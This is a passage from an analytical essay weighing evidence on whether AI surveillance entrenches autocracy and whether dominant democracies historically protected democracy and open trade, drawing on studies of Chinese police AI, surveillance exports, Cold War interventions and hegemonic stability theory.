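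This is good evidence that police AI suppresses some protest, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The basic estimate of a quarter is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, but it meets a stricter one when the economists control for local income, population and government revenue together. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

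Their data include one direct sign of AI replacing enforcers. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The shift is modest, and people still have to read what the system produces.

Repression also helped the AI firms. Within two years of a firm's first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Many of these were for commercial customers, because a firm with access to police video can use what it learns in other products. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. In seeking control, the government paid for innovation, which then gave it better tools. Economists have usually expected autocracy to stifle innovation, because inventors fear that the state will seize what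 they build. That fear can still break the cycle if it outweighs the value of the contracts.

More recent evidence suggests that the tools have not given Beijing anything close to total control. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests, has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital surveillance has expanded. In 2022, protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship, and some protesters directly criticised the central leadership. Surveillance makes it harder to organise, but it doesn't resolve grievances such as unpaid wages and lost land. It may even create discontent, because people who know they are being watched and misled lose trust in the institutions responsible.

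This is compatible with the findings on facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues estimated protest relative to what would have happened without police AI, so total protest can still rise if grievances grow faster than police capacity. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent, but they also emphasise how much China still relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. So far, AI has mostly helped Chinese enforcers do their work and has replaced few of them.

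### Selling surveillance abroad

The same economists then studied who buys this technology from other countries. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, mainly from company announcements. China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

The two countries sell to different customers. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies.

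| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Richer countries buy more of everything, so the economists compared surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies and controlled for the size of each economy. China's exports of surveillance AI were still tilted towards autocracies and weak democracies, by about 22 percentage points, but its exports of other advanced technologies were not. American exports of surveillance AI had no such tilt. Chinese aid didn't explain the pattern.

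The timing of purchases is the best clue to what the buyers wanted. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, but not in the years just before or after. They also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest. Mature democracies' purchases of Chinese surveillance AI didn't change in response to unrest, and their elections didn't clearly get worse.

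In autocracies and weak democracies, by contrast, buying Chinese AI during unrest was associated with less fair elections and more media bias. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused the decline. A ruler who has decided to tighten control may buy cameras, harass the opposition and pressure newspapers at the same time. They also found that only 1 of the 21 countries that had bought an above-median amount during unrest later became a full democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in nine, so this result is only suggestive.

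AI may have the greatest effect on countries that are only partly authoritarian. China spent decades building its network of local informants and officials before it added AI. Carrozza and colleagues argue that a government without such a network can now buy key parts of a surveillance system ready-made, and that the system may outlast the government that bought it. Their examples of interested buyers include Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia, as well as Myanmar's military junta.

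The political-risk analyst Ian Bremmer, writing in the Nepali Times, thinks AI could eventually make closed political systems the most stable of all. Twenty years ago he described a "J-curve", in which very closed countries are fairly stable, very open ones are more stable still, and those in between are the least stable. He offers his new view as opinion, without measurements, but it would explain why a half-closed government might find surveillance attractive. Opening up would mean passing through a dangerous period, while becoming more closed would get easier.

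### Democracies sell it too

Judging by the table above, China accounts for only about a quarter of the surveillance deals made by autocracies and weak democracies, although defenders of democratic dominance often treat the spread of surveillance as a Chinese problem. These countries made an average of 8.5 deals each, 2.2 of them with China. German, Israeli and American companies also export the technology. Only 3 of the 23 American firms in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had published policies restricting such sales, and those policies differed. Microsoft, for instance, stopped selling to police departments.

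Elections also tended to get worse after autocracies and weak democracies bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although this estimate is less precise. If China refused to sell to a ruler facing unrest, the ruler could presumably find another supplier.

Despite this objection, China is the only large exporter with a strong tilt towards authoritarian buyers. American firms' restrictions don't explain the pattern, which was much the same before they adopted them. But to keep surveillance tools out of autocrats' hands, democracies could start by controlling their own exports, which doesn't require AI dominance.

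### Rulers who hear only good news

Censorship and fear can also mislead the ruler who relies on them. Officials hide failures from their superiors, newspapers leave them out, and citizens say what is safe. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace have argued that AI may make this worse, because a system that learns from distorted data will repeat the distortions and make them look objective. Democracies have distorted data too, but election defeats and hostile newspapers force their leaders to notice some of their mistakes.

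When people are afraid to speak honestly, AI's usefulness to an autocrat depends on what he wants to know. It can't reliably tell him whether farmers support his land policy if they are afraid to complain. It can still help him identify who was in the square on Tuesday, because camera footage doesn't depend on people being honest. The measured success of facial recognition in China fits this distinction. AI could therefore make a government better at catching its opponents without helping it understand why so many people oppose it.

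Suppressing protest can leave a government even less informed about local problems. Beraja and colleagues mention a theory that Beijing tolerates news of local unrest because it reveals what local officials would rather hide. When police use AI to prevent a protest over a polluted river, they also keep the central government from learning about the pollution.

Over the years, bad information may weaken an authoritarian state's economy and lead to terrible policies. But a badly informed government can still be impossible to overthrow, leaving its people to live under those policies. Neighbouring countries are also at risk, because a leader is more likely to start a war if his advisers and AI systems all predict that it will be quick.

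If Amodei's surveillance forecast came true, it would remove part of the problem, because a government could use AI to infer people's opinions from their private conversations instead of relying on what they say in public. But people who know that a machine is monitoring their private conversations will start to censor those too.

### From repression at home to rule abroad

The case for democratic dominance also depends on the claim that an authoritarian state leading in AI would coerce other countries. Repression at home is poor evidence for that claim. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* calls it strange that Amodei argues for arming the United States against China when he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's AI.

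A government can want total obedience from its own citizens and have limited aims elsewhere. The export data show foreign governments choosing to buy surveillance systems, often when they are in trouble, and companies willing to sell. This doesn't establish that a government that represses its own citizens also wants to control other countries. Beijing may be subsidising the sales as part of its foreign policy, but Beraja and colleagues say they couldn't test this with their data.

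A warning from the defence analyst Paul Scharre fits the export data better. In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, which Siddarth (2023) reviews in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, he warns that democracies risk a "creeping tide of techno-authoritarianism" around the world if they don't lead in AI and shape the rules for it. This could happen simply because the leading supplier builds its products for police states and other governments find them useful, even if nobody plans a conquest.

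Amodei would reply that the stakes are too high to rely on a rival's good intentions, whatever its leaders want today. But the same argument gives China equal reason to fear an American lead, and it doesn't show how likely China is to attack. China's behaviour towards Taiwan and its other neighbours is much better evidence of that than its surveillance cameras in Xinjiang.

### Several AI autocracies at once

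A balance of power would prevent one authoritarian state from ruling everyone else, but Amodei points out that it could still leave the world divided into autocratic spheres, like the three superstates in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which are permanently at war but cannot conquer one another. Each government could keep repressing its own people, who would have no powerful AI to resist with.

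Parity between blocs does not help people under authoritarian rule, because a ruler who wants to stay in power needs better AI than his own citizens have, and how his AI compares with America's hardly matters. Even a government well behind the leading countries might have good enough AI. Chinese police were already buying facial recognition through tens of thousands of contracts before 2020, when the United States had not yet restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Withholding chips could delay tools that are still only predicted, but it won't remove the cameras already installed.

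Under parity, outsiders could still help by taking in refugees, publishing news that censors have removed or, as Amodei suggests, using their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. But better surveillance would make this help more dangerous to accept, and if several neighbouring countries were AI-enabled autocracies, a dissident who crossed the border might be no safer.

Amodei also wants an international taboo, with the worst uses of powerful AI, such as mass surveillance, treated as crimes against humanity. A taboo doesn't require one bloc to dominate AI, but if rival blocs were equally strong, nobody could force a major power to respect it, and the governments most inclined to break it would have the strongest reasons to keep doing so.

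Amodei hopes that a democratic coalition with predominant AI could contain autocracies and restrict their abuses, which is less than freeing the people who live under them. Freeing them would mean forcing a nuclear-armed government to give up power, or overthrowing it and finding something better to replace it. A dominant bloc might be able to do this, but it would have to want to, even when leaving the dictator alone was cheaper or more profitable.

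## Whether powerful democracies protected democracy in the past

Political scientists have tested whether the power of democracies kept free societies free, in one case using two centuries of data. Democracy did best when the strongest states were democracies. But the United States also helped many dictators in poorer countries, and some democracies have become less democratic while part of the US-led order.

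### Democracy under four world orders

The broadest evidence comes from Carles Boix's *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011). Boix mainly studied whether countries become democratic as they grow richer. Using data on sovereign states from 1800 to 2000, he found that they generally do, but much more readily in some periods than in others. He attributes this variation to great powers, which intervene in the politics of weaker countries and choose whom to help based on their own system of government and the rivals they face.

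Boix classified each year by listing the great powers, noting which of them were democracies, and checking whether their alliances followed political lines. This gave him four kinds of world order:

- Authoritarian hegemony (1800–1848). After Napoleon's defeat, the monarchies of the Holy Alliance acted together to crush liberal revolts in Naples, Piedmont, Spain and elsewhere.
- Cross-cutting alliances (1849–1917). Democracies and autocracies allied with one another, as the French Republic did with the Russian tsar, so neither had much reason to change the governments of smaller countries.
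- Democratic order (1918–1932 and 1991–2000). All the great powers were democracies, at least in Boix's classification.
- Polarised order (1933–1990). Democratic and authoritarian powers faced each other in rival camps, as in the Cold War.

Boix counts a country as a democracy if its elections are free and competitive, voters or their legislature can hold the government to account, and at least half of the men can vote. He also uses a score that runs from 0 (no democracy) to 1 (full democracy). The last column of this table, calculated from his estimates, shows how much a country's score changes over ten years when its income per person doubles.

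| World order | Share of countries that were democracies | Change in score when income doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian hegemony | Close to none | −0.02 |
| Cross-cutting alliances | Rising | +0.06 |
| Democratic order | Over two-fifths in 1920, almost two-thirds by 2000 | +0.12 |
| Polarised order | 30% to 40% between 1960 and 1990 | +0.07 |

Economic growth promoted democracy most when the great powers were democracies, and did not promote it under the Holy Alliance. For example, among countries with incomes above $3,000 per person (in 1996 dollars), three-quarters were democracies between the world wars, fewer than half during the Cold War, and about 60% soon after the Soviet Union fell.

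The years from 1849 to 1917 give less clear support to the view that powerful democracies help democracy elsewhere. Britain was very powerful then, but it allied with emperors when that suited it, and according to Boix, no great power made a serious effort to spread democracy. Even so, the revolutions of 1848 started a long wave of democratisation, which peaked in 1920. Democracy could apparently spread without a great power promoting it, as long as the great powers were not working together to stop it.

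Boix's label for the interwar years is also generous. Mussolini ruled Italy for ten of the fifteen years from 1918 to 1932, and the Bolsheviks ruled Russia throughout. More accurately, the democracies had just won a world war, and no authoritarian power was yet strong enough to challenge them.

Alliances provide a more direct test, because they differ between countries in the same year. Boix found that allies of the United States were more likely to become democracies and less likely to stop being democracies. During the Cold War, however, American allies were no less likely than other countries to stop being democracies, and his estimates suggest that the alliance may have made this slightly more likely. An alliance with the Soviet Union made a transition to democracy less likely, and Soviet control lowered a country's democracy score by almost 0.2. Alliances with Britain and France made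 no clear difference. Powerful democracies therefore did not reliably protect democracy, although American power helped in some circumstances.

### Shocks and waves

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky studies sudden changes in power instead of long periods. In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) and his book *Aftershocks* (2017), he argues that democracy, fascism and communism all spread in the twentieth century after "hegemonic shocks", which are abrupt rises or declines of great powers. The main examples are the two world wars, the Great Depression and the Soviet collapse. A shock can change other countries' governments in three ways:

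1. The winner imposes its system by force. Occupying a country is cheaper and seems more legitimate just after a great war, and the Soviet Union used that opportunity in Eastern Europe.
2. The rising power changes other countries' incentives by offering trade, aid and protection. The Marshall Plan, under which the United States paid for much of Western Europe's recovery, rewarded governments that chose democracy over communism.
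3. Other countries imitate success. After 1918, more than a dozen new European states adopted parliaments and universal suffrage, although Washington did little to make them. In the 1930s, many people admired Germany instead, because it was recovering from the Depression and they blamed the Depression on the American system.

Foreigners can imitate a strong country's system whether or not that country wants to spread it, because a shock shows them which kind of government works, or at least seems to.

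Gunitsky measured power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines population, industry and military strength. He then compared changes in a great power's share of the leading states' power with later changes in democracy around the world. *Robustness Checks*, the statistical supplement to his 2014 article, contains estimates for three powers. Suppose one of them gained two percentage points of power a year for five years. If his power shares run from 0 to 1, as seems likely, the estimates imply these changes in an average country's democracy score, on a scale from −10 to 10:

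| Rising power | Change in an average country's score |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.2 |
| Soviet Union | −0.5 |
| Nazi Germany | −0.6 |

These effects are small for an average country, though a wave usually brings large changes in some countries and none in others. The two dictatorships seem to have done more harm than the United States did good, which fits the view that preventing authoritarian dominance matters more than achieving democratic dominance. But the comparison is rough because the three estimates cover different years and the German one is not statistically significant in another version of the analysis. The American result is more robust, remaining significant in five of six versions when Gunitsky measured power by GDP.

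### Why democratic waves recede

Democratic waves tend to lose much of what they gain. Nearly all the new democracies of 1918 had failed by the Second World War, and many African countries that held free elections after the Soviet collapse later returned to authoritarian rule. Gunitsky (2014), in *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, calls this pattern "overstretch" and compares it to a stock market bubble. A shock briefly makes reform so attractive that countries attempt it without the institutions to sustain it.

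He identifies four reasons for the retreat. Opposition groups that agreed only on removing the old ruler fall out once the ruler is gone. The remaining autocrats study how others fell and take precautions. People who have watched a neighbouring country succeed overestimate their own chances. The great power that pushed for reform loses interest or finds other priorities.

In a published discussion of *Aftershocks* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*), Gunitsky says that this argument does not apply to the authoritarian waves of the twentieth century. Outside armies destroyed fascism, and Soviet force kept communist governments in place until Moscow stopped using it. The reviewer Kyle Lascurettes doubts that democratic waves are so different, since authoritarian waves could also weaken when enthusiasm fades and the sponsor is distracted. But if Gunitsky is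 right, a sudden rise in authoritarian power is harder to undo than a sudden rise in democratic power.

Lascurettes also questions whether the theory has cause and effect the right way round in 1989. On Gunitsky's index, the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in the mid-1980s and declined only slightly between 1985 and 1988. Its power fell most steeply between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments had already begun to collapse in Eastern Europe. The loss of those allies may therefore have been as much a cause of the Soviet decline as a result of it. Gunitsky replies that he is willing to accept that Soviet reforms set off the shock, but that the important point for him is that the shock then changed governments elsewhere.

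That is a fair defence of the theory, but it makes the theory less useful to advocates of hard power. The largest advance of democracy in the data began when Mikhail Gorbachev decided to stop using force to keep communist governments in power. American pressure may have contributed to his decision, though the Soviet army had not been defeated.

Some waves also began without a shock among the great powers. *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018), also by Gunitsky, sorts thirteen waves partly by whether they began with such a change or with links between neighbouring countries. The revolutions of 1848 and the Arab Spring of 2011 spread from neighbour to neighbour. Most of the gains from both were short-lived, so democracy does not reliably last longer when it spreads without a great power.

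### Winning the great wars

Kevin Narizny argues that power has mattered to the spread of democracy over a longer period. In "Anglo-American Primacy and the Global Spread of Democracy" (*World Politics*, 2012), he points out that Britain and then the United States have been the world's leading powers for three centuries. They were on the winning side of every conflict that decided the balance of power, from the War of the Spanish Succession to the Cold War. They spread ideas and institutions that favoured democracy in many of their colonies, conquests and client states, and they defeated rivals whose victory would have been ruinous for democracy.

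The claim about colonies is the weaker of the two. Britain was not a democracy for much of this time. Boix notes that only slightly over 10% of British men could vote after the electoral reform of the early 1830s. Britain also ruled most of its colonial subjects without letting them choose the government. After allowing for income, neighbours and other factors, Gunitsky found that former British colonies were clearly more democratic in only one of a set of six models in his supplement.

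The claim about defeated rivals is much stronger. If Nazi Germany had won the Second World War, few democracies would have survived in Europe, however well designed their institutions were. Regressions can't measure the benefit of defeating Germany very well, because they compare what happened in different countries, and the worst outcome never happened.

Britain and the United States defeated Hitler in alliance with the Soviet Union, whose soldiers did most of the fighting against the German army. Boix finds the war years hard to classify for this reason. The democracies needed enough power to win as part of a coalition, so their victory does not simply show that democracies need to be stronger than everyone else. They did not dominate the Soviet Union, which controlled Eastern Europe for the next four decades.

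### Helping dictators and choosing winners

The evidence looks worse for the United States when researchers study what it did in particular countries. In *Superpower Interventions and their Consequences for Democracy*, Easterly, Satyanath and Berger (2008) compiled data on American and Soviet interventions during the Cold War. Countries that attract interventions may already be heading towards dictatorship, so they tried to separate the effect of the intervention from whatever had prompted it. They found that intervention lowered a country's later level of democracy by about 33%, whether it came from the democratic United States or the Soviet Union.

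The final version of the study, *Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy?* (2013), is more cautious. Berger, Corvalan and colleagues used newly declassified documents to include secret service operations. American interventions to prop up a leader were associated with significant declines in democracy in the short and medium term. The estimated effect of Soviet interventions was about as large, but less certain. The harm faded once the intervention ended, though long interventions did a lot of damage.

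These results contradict the idea that a powerful democracy can be trusted to support democracy wherever it gets involved. They don't show that the two superpowers were equally bad for democracy overall. A study of interventions leaves out the countries that stayed democratic because a superpower deterred an invasion, as well as what foreigners learned by watching how Americans and Russians lived.

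The United States also intervened in other countries' elections. Using the definition in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (2016), the political scientist Dov Levin found 81 cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States tried to determine the result of a foreign election, and 36 in which the Soviet Union or Russia did. Together they intervened in about one in nine competitive elections for national leaders, according to his Oxford University Press essay *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extends the data to 2014 and contains 37.4% more cases, which would bring the total to about 160.

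Not all of these interventions were attacks on democracy. In 1948, the United States helped Italy's Christian Democrats beat an alliance led by communists, and Italy remained a democracy. Still, Levin argues in *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016) that foreign help usually raises the favoured candidate's chances significantly. When a superpower helps choose the winner, voters have less control over who governs them, even if the winner respects the constitution.

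### Backsliding inside the liberal order

The end of the Cold War removed the main reason for supporting anti-communist dictators. The United States had no equal, and it encouraged former communist countries to join an order built on trade, investment and international organisations. Many Western leaders expected membership to secure the new democracies.

Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2023), in *The International Liberal Foundations of Democratic Backsliding*, tested this expectation on 97 democracies between 1992 and 2021. They measured integration by a country's openness to trade and investment, and counted a country as backsliding if its electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1 over a continuous period of decline. A one-standard-deviation increase in integration more than doubled the odds of backsliding, which would raise a 5% chance to about 10%.

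They argue that integration helps elected leaders who want to weaken democracy from within:

- Foreign money lets them claim credit for growth and reward supporters.
- They can blame foreign institutions for whatever goes wrong, even while taking the money.
- Other members are slow to punish them, because they hope that continued membership will eventually improve their behaviour.

Hungary is the main example. It joined the European Union in 2004 and ranked in the top tenth of countries for economic integration when Viktor Orbán's party won the 2010 election. Between 2014 and 2020, EU spending in Hungary equaled 3.43% of the country's national income and paid for almost all of its public investment. Hafner-Burton and Schneider describe how Orbán's government used public contracts to build a loyal business elite while it filled courts and other institutions with its supporters. By 2019, Hungary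 was no longer classified as a democracy in the index they use.

Integration did not make Orbán want more power, and the Netherlands and Belgium were more integrated than Hungary without a similar decline in democracy. The statistical results fit this, since the effect was larger when the governing parties had little respect for opponents and minority rights, and smaller where courts, legislatures and civil society could hold the government to account. The effect also appeared among rich countries and those with long democratic traditions. So the liberal order seems to have strengthened whoever was in charge, which was dangerous if they disliked democracy.

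The study is a working paper, and a statistical association cannot rule out every other explanation, although the result survived many checks. The study also measures economic integration, not American power. But membership in the American-led order was one of the main ways American power was supposed to protect democracy, and the study found no clear sign that integration helped countries become democratic either.

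### When powerful democracies helped

Much of the disagreement between these studies can be explained by what the powerful democracy wanted. During the Cold War, the United States wanted governments that would not side with the Soviet Union. A democracy could be such a government in a country with a large middle class. But in poor and unequal countries, Boix argues, free elections seemed more likely to end in revolution, so the United States preferred a friendly dictator.

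During South Korea's political crisis of 1979–80, the United States feared a revolution like the one that had just overthrown its ally in Iran, and preferred to keep authoritarian rule. In 1987, when South Korea was much richer, the United States strongly supported its transition to democracy. The Soviet Union still existed in 1987, so the presence of a rival does not by itself explain American policy. American officials also had to believe that democracy would be stable.

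Commercial interests may have mattered too. *Commercial Imperialism?* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2012) found that after CIA interventions, the target countries imported much more from the United States, especially in industries where American firms were less competitive. Their exports to the United States did not change. This pattern is hard to explain by a wish to spread democracy or even to contain communism.

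Boix expects a democratic hegemon to be more willing to let allies hold elections when it has no rival, because a hostile winner would have no other great power to turn to. Even then, the hegemon may make exceptions for strategically valuable countries. After 1990, for example, the United States continued to support most authoritarian governments in the Middle East.

However, rivalry also gave the United States reasons to help democracy. In the roundtable on his book, Gunitsky suggests that a rising power's behaviour depends on how much others constrain it and how threatened it feels. The table summarises his account of American policy.

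| Period | Constraints on the United States | Threat it perceived | What it did abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1918 | Considerable | Low | Little to promote democracy |
| After 1945 | Fewer | High | Intensive involvement, including the Marshall Plan |
| 1990s | Very few | Low | Less intensive involvement, with little rebuilding of institutions |
| After September 2001 | Very few | High | Regime change by force |

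The United States put the most effort into rebuilding democracies after 1945, when it feared losing Western Europe to communism. Boix and Gunitsky can both be right, because having a rival made the United States invest in democracy where it thought democracy would succeed and support dictators where it thought democracy would fail. A bloc without a rival would have less reason to do either, so its behaviour would depend more on whether its voters cared about democracy abroad.

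It also matters whether a powerful democracy is protecting existing democracies or creating new ones. Boix found that during the Cold War, higher income protected existing democracies almost as well as it did under a democratic order, but did less than half as much to bring about new ones. Of the 53 countries that were democracies in 1960, 45 were also democracies in 1990. This comparison can miss interruptions, since Chile had an elected government in both years but a military dictatorship for more than half the time between them. Still, most established democracies survived, while both superpowers blocked new ones.

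Hard power is probably better suited to protecting democracies than to creating them. An army can stop another army from overthrowing an elected government, whose institutions can then carry on. Creating a democracy requires local parties, courts and soldiers to accept that their side may lose an election. Foreign troops can't force them to accept this, and in the bubble-like democratic waves that Gunitsky describes, outsiders often mistook a new constitution for this acceptance.

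### How little history there is

The evidence is more limited than the sample sizes make it look. Boix's main analysis of world orders has 989 observations, and many of Gunitsky's models use about 7,000. But every country lives under the same world order in a given year, so thousands of observations from the twentieth century contain only about 100 annual values for American power. Boix's two democratic orders last 25 years in total. If some other worldwide change in those years also favoured democracy, his data would make it very hard to separate that change's effect from the influence of democratic great powers.

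Gunitsky's account includes only about five hegemonic shocks, and they were not all independent, because the Second World War grew partly out of the First. It is also hard to decide which changes in power count as shocks while ignoring the waves that came after them. The reviewer David Edelstein asks how anyone could recognise a shock while it was happening. Without these problems, it would be fairly impressive that all five shocks favoured the rising power's system, since five coin tosses would produce that result only about once in 32 times.

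Other things changed along with the balance of power. Democracy survived in Western Europe after 1945, and American protection, rapid growth, new European institutions and fresh memories of fascism probably all helped. When Boix allowed for the number of democracies on a country's continent, the estimated effect of the less friendly world orders on transitions to democracy fell by about a third. Some of what looks like the influence of great powers may therefore be the influence of neighbours, although great powers also affect whether those neighbours are democracies.

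The end date of the data also matters. Boix's data stop in 2000, near the high point of democracy's advance after the Cold War, while Hafner-Burton and Schneider's run to 2021 and include much of the later decline. Data ending in 1928 would also have made the record of democratic victors look encouraging.

Finally, none of the powerful democracies in these studies was dominant, except perhaps the United States during the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons. Even after 1991, Russia kept a nuclear arsenal large enough to deter an attack, and China could refuse American demands about its own government. The historical record therefore provides no direct evidence about a bloc whose demands no other country could refuse.

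### What carries over to AI

The best-supported lesson for AI is that democracies should be strong enough to stop authoritarian powers from conquering them. Soviet control did great and lasting damage to democracy, and there is no reason to expect AI to make rule by a foreign dictatorship gentler. But Western democracies stayed free of Soviet control while the Soviet Union was also a superpower. Their survival shows that deterrence can work, but leaves open whether they would have been safer if the United States had been able to disarm everyone else.

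Advocates of dominance can find more support in the 1990s, when democracy spread quickly and the United States had no equal. Boix's reasoning suggests that a bloc dominant in AI could also safely let other countries choose their governments. It might still make exceptions for autocracies that offer cheap electricity or sites for data centres, just as oil and military bases gave Washington reasons to tolerate Arab monarchies.

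Amodei proposes admitting countries to a coalition if they promise not to use AI for repression. The European Union also had conditions for joining, and Hungary met them. The trouble began six years later, when the other members had to decide whether to punish a country they had already admitted. A coalition that could cut off a member's chips would have a stronger penalty than the EU had, but its members would also have to be willing to use it against an ally.

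Imitation may work differently with AI. People copied American institutions after 1918 because they thought democracy had helped America win. A lead in AI could come from a head start in chips or a few very good companies, and foreigners might not see it as evidence for either elections or one-party rule. If they did credit the political system, a sudden Chinese lead could make authoritarian government more attractive everywhere, even if Beijing didn't try to export it. Gunitsky notes that China has so far preferred business deals to spreading its political system, though he doubts this will last. His theory applies only to sudden changes, so a lead that shifted by a few months in either direction might have no such effect.

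AI could also make repression easier, which would undermine the main pattern in Boix's data. In his theory, rich and powerful people accept democracy when they would lose less by losing an election than by holding on to power by force. Economic growth helps because it makes the losses from an election more bearable. If AI made it easy to suppress opponents, growth might no longer be enough, and a country could become rich under a friendly democratic hegemon without its rulers having to share power.

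There is also no historical example of a dominant democracy losing its own democracy. The closest case is Germany, which was a great power but far from dominant when Hitler became chancellor in 1933. Boix dates the end of the first democratic order to that year. Defeating Hitler took an alliance of other great powers, and a dominant bloc that lost its democracy would face no such alliance.

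## Whether a dominant power keeps markets free

Admirers of American power credit it with preserving both democracy and open trade. For the claim about trade, they usually rely on hegemonic stability theory, the idea that world trade stays open when one state is strong enough to keep it open. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) describes the theory as the view that concentrating power in one dominant state helps strong international rules develop. The theory fits things like safe shipping, which a dominant state has reason to provide to everyone, but it fits AI chips much less well because that state can withhold them from anyone it chooses.

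### Why one large state might pay for open trade

The economist Charles Kindleberger developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why the Great Depression was so deep and so long. Before 1914, he argued, Britain had steadied the world economy. It bought other countries' goods when nobody else would, kept lending abroad in bad years, and supplied cash during banking panics. By 1929 Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States was able but unwilling to take over. Congress raised tariffs in 1930, other countries retaliated, and each government protected itself at the others' expense.

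Stephen Krasner, a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to trade. According to Middlebury College's *Hegemonic stability theory*, his main hypothesis was that a hegemon gives other states reasons to accept open trade. It can offer them access to its large market and threaten to withdraw it. Krasner tested this on the period since 1820, and it fitted only about half the time. Between the world wars the United States had the largest economy but kept its tariffs high. After 1960 trade kept opening even though America's share of the world economy was shrinking.

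The theory treats open trade as a public good, meaning that once anyone provides it, everyone can use it, even those who paid nothing. Suppose keeping the sea lanes open costs 100 a year and is worth 300 a year to all countries together.

| Who pays | Benefit to those who pay | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state with 40% of the benefit | 120 | 100 | +20 |
| One state with 25% of the benefit | 75 | 100 | −25 |
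| Two states with 25% each, together | 150 | 100 | +50 |

Suppose that keeping sea lanes open costs 100 and brings the world benefits worth 300. If the largest state receives 40% of those benefits, it gains 120, so it will pay the full cost alone, and the other countries get benefits worth 180 for free. If its share falls to 30%, it gains only 90 and stops paying, and the world loses the entire 300. Kindleberger feared that something like this would happen whenever a hegemon declined.

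### Replacing the hegemon with a group

The last row of the table shows the main objection to the theory. If two states with 25% each split the cost, each pays 50 and gains 75. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, points out that the theory assumes both that the issue involves a public good and that states cannot act collectively to provide it. He thinks the second assumption is likely to fail, in which case the theory may be wrong.

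In this example neither partner can cheat the other and still enjoy open sea lanes, because half the money isn't enough to keep them open. Cooperation gets harder with more states. With four states of 25% each, any two could cover the cost, and each would prefer to leave it to two of the others. With 100 states of equal size, at least 34 would have to contribute, and most would hope that others did.

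Keohane argues that states create institutions to make such bargains easier. Shared rules save them from negotiating everything from scratch, and regular reporting shows who has kept their promises. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* applies this to the great powers and suggests that several of them can act as a "group hegemon". However large they are, they need an organisation to enforce agreements, because without one they will distrust one another and break their promises when it suits them.

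Trade since the Second World War mostly supports the objectors. The American share of the world economy fell, yet governments went on cutting tariffs and set up the World Trade Organization in 1995. A defender of the theory can reply that the United States was still by far the strongest country in 1995, and that other governments joined partly to get into its market. The matter is hard to settle because there are only two hegemons to study, Britain and the United States.

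For AI, the objection supports something like Amodei's coalition more than the White House's idea of dominance by one country. If several democracies can share the burden of keeping trade open, none of them needs to be stronger than all the others.

### Who gets the benefits

Snidal also separates a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. In the benevolent version, the hegemon pays and everyone else benefits. In the coercive version, it makes the others contribute, and it may charge them more than the service costs.

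The state with 40% of the benefit in the example could use its navy to collect 170 a year from the rest of the world. It would then gain 190, instead of the 20 it gains under benevolent hegemony, and all the other countries together would gain 10 instead of 180. The sea lanes are equally open and the total gain is 200 in both cases, so a measure of how much countries trade could show no difference between them.

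To collect the 170, the hegemon must be able to turn away ships that don't pay, and safe passage is then no longer a public good. AI chips were never a public good, because a chip in one data centre can't serve another at the same moment and the seller can refuse any buyer. Some products of advanced AI are closer to public goods. When Anthropic's model helped Firefox's makers fix security flaws, everyone who used the browser benefited. A dominant bloc could easily share security fixes while restricting access to chips.

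### Trade after CIA interventions

The United States used its influence over weaker governments to sell its own goods. Berger and colleagues examined 166 countries between 1947 and 1989 to study trade after CIA interventions. They counted a country as under American influence in any year when the CIA had installed its leader or was secretly helping its leader stay in power. Chile, for instance, counts from 1964 to 1970 under Eduardo Frei, drops out under Salvador Allende, and counts again from 1973 to 1988 under Augusto Pinochet. Fifty-one countries had at least one such intervention.

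The economists compared each country's imports across years with and without American influence, allowing for income, changes of leader, trade agreements and worldwide trends. Imports from the United States were roughly 30% higher in the years of influence, while total imports hardly changed, so American goods had replaced goods from other countries.

Berger and colleagues also tested several innocent explanations:

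- If trade with the United States had simply become cheaper, American firms should have gained most in the industries where they were strongest. They gained most where they were weakest.
- If the new leaders had merely been friendlier to capitalism, they should have bought more from other Western countries too. They didn't.
- American aid and loans also rose, but could explain at most 16% of the effect.

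The best explanation seems to be that the governments themselves bought American goods, since the effect was close to zero in countries where government made up the smallest share of the economy.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Using only year-to-year changes, the economists estimated an increase of about 9%, which was not statistically significant. They expected this method to understate the effect, because many interventions began or ended partway through a year.

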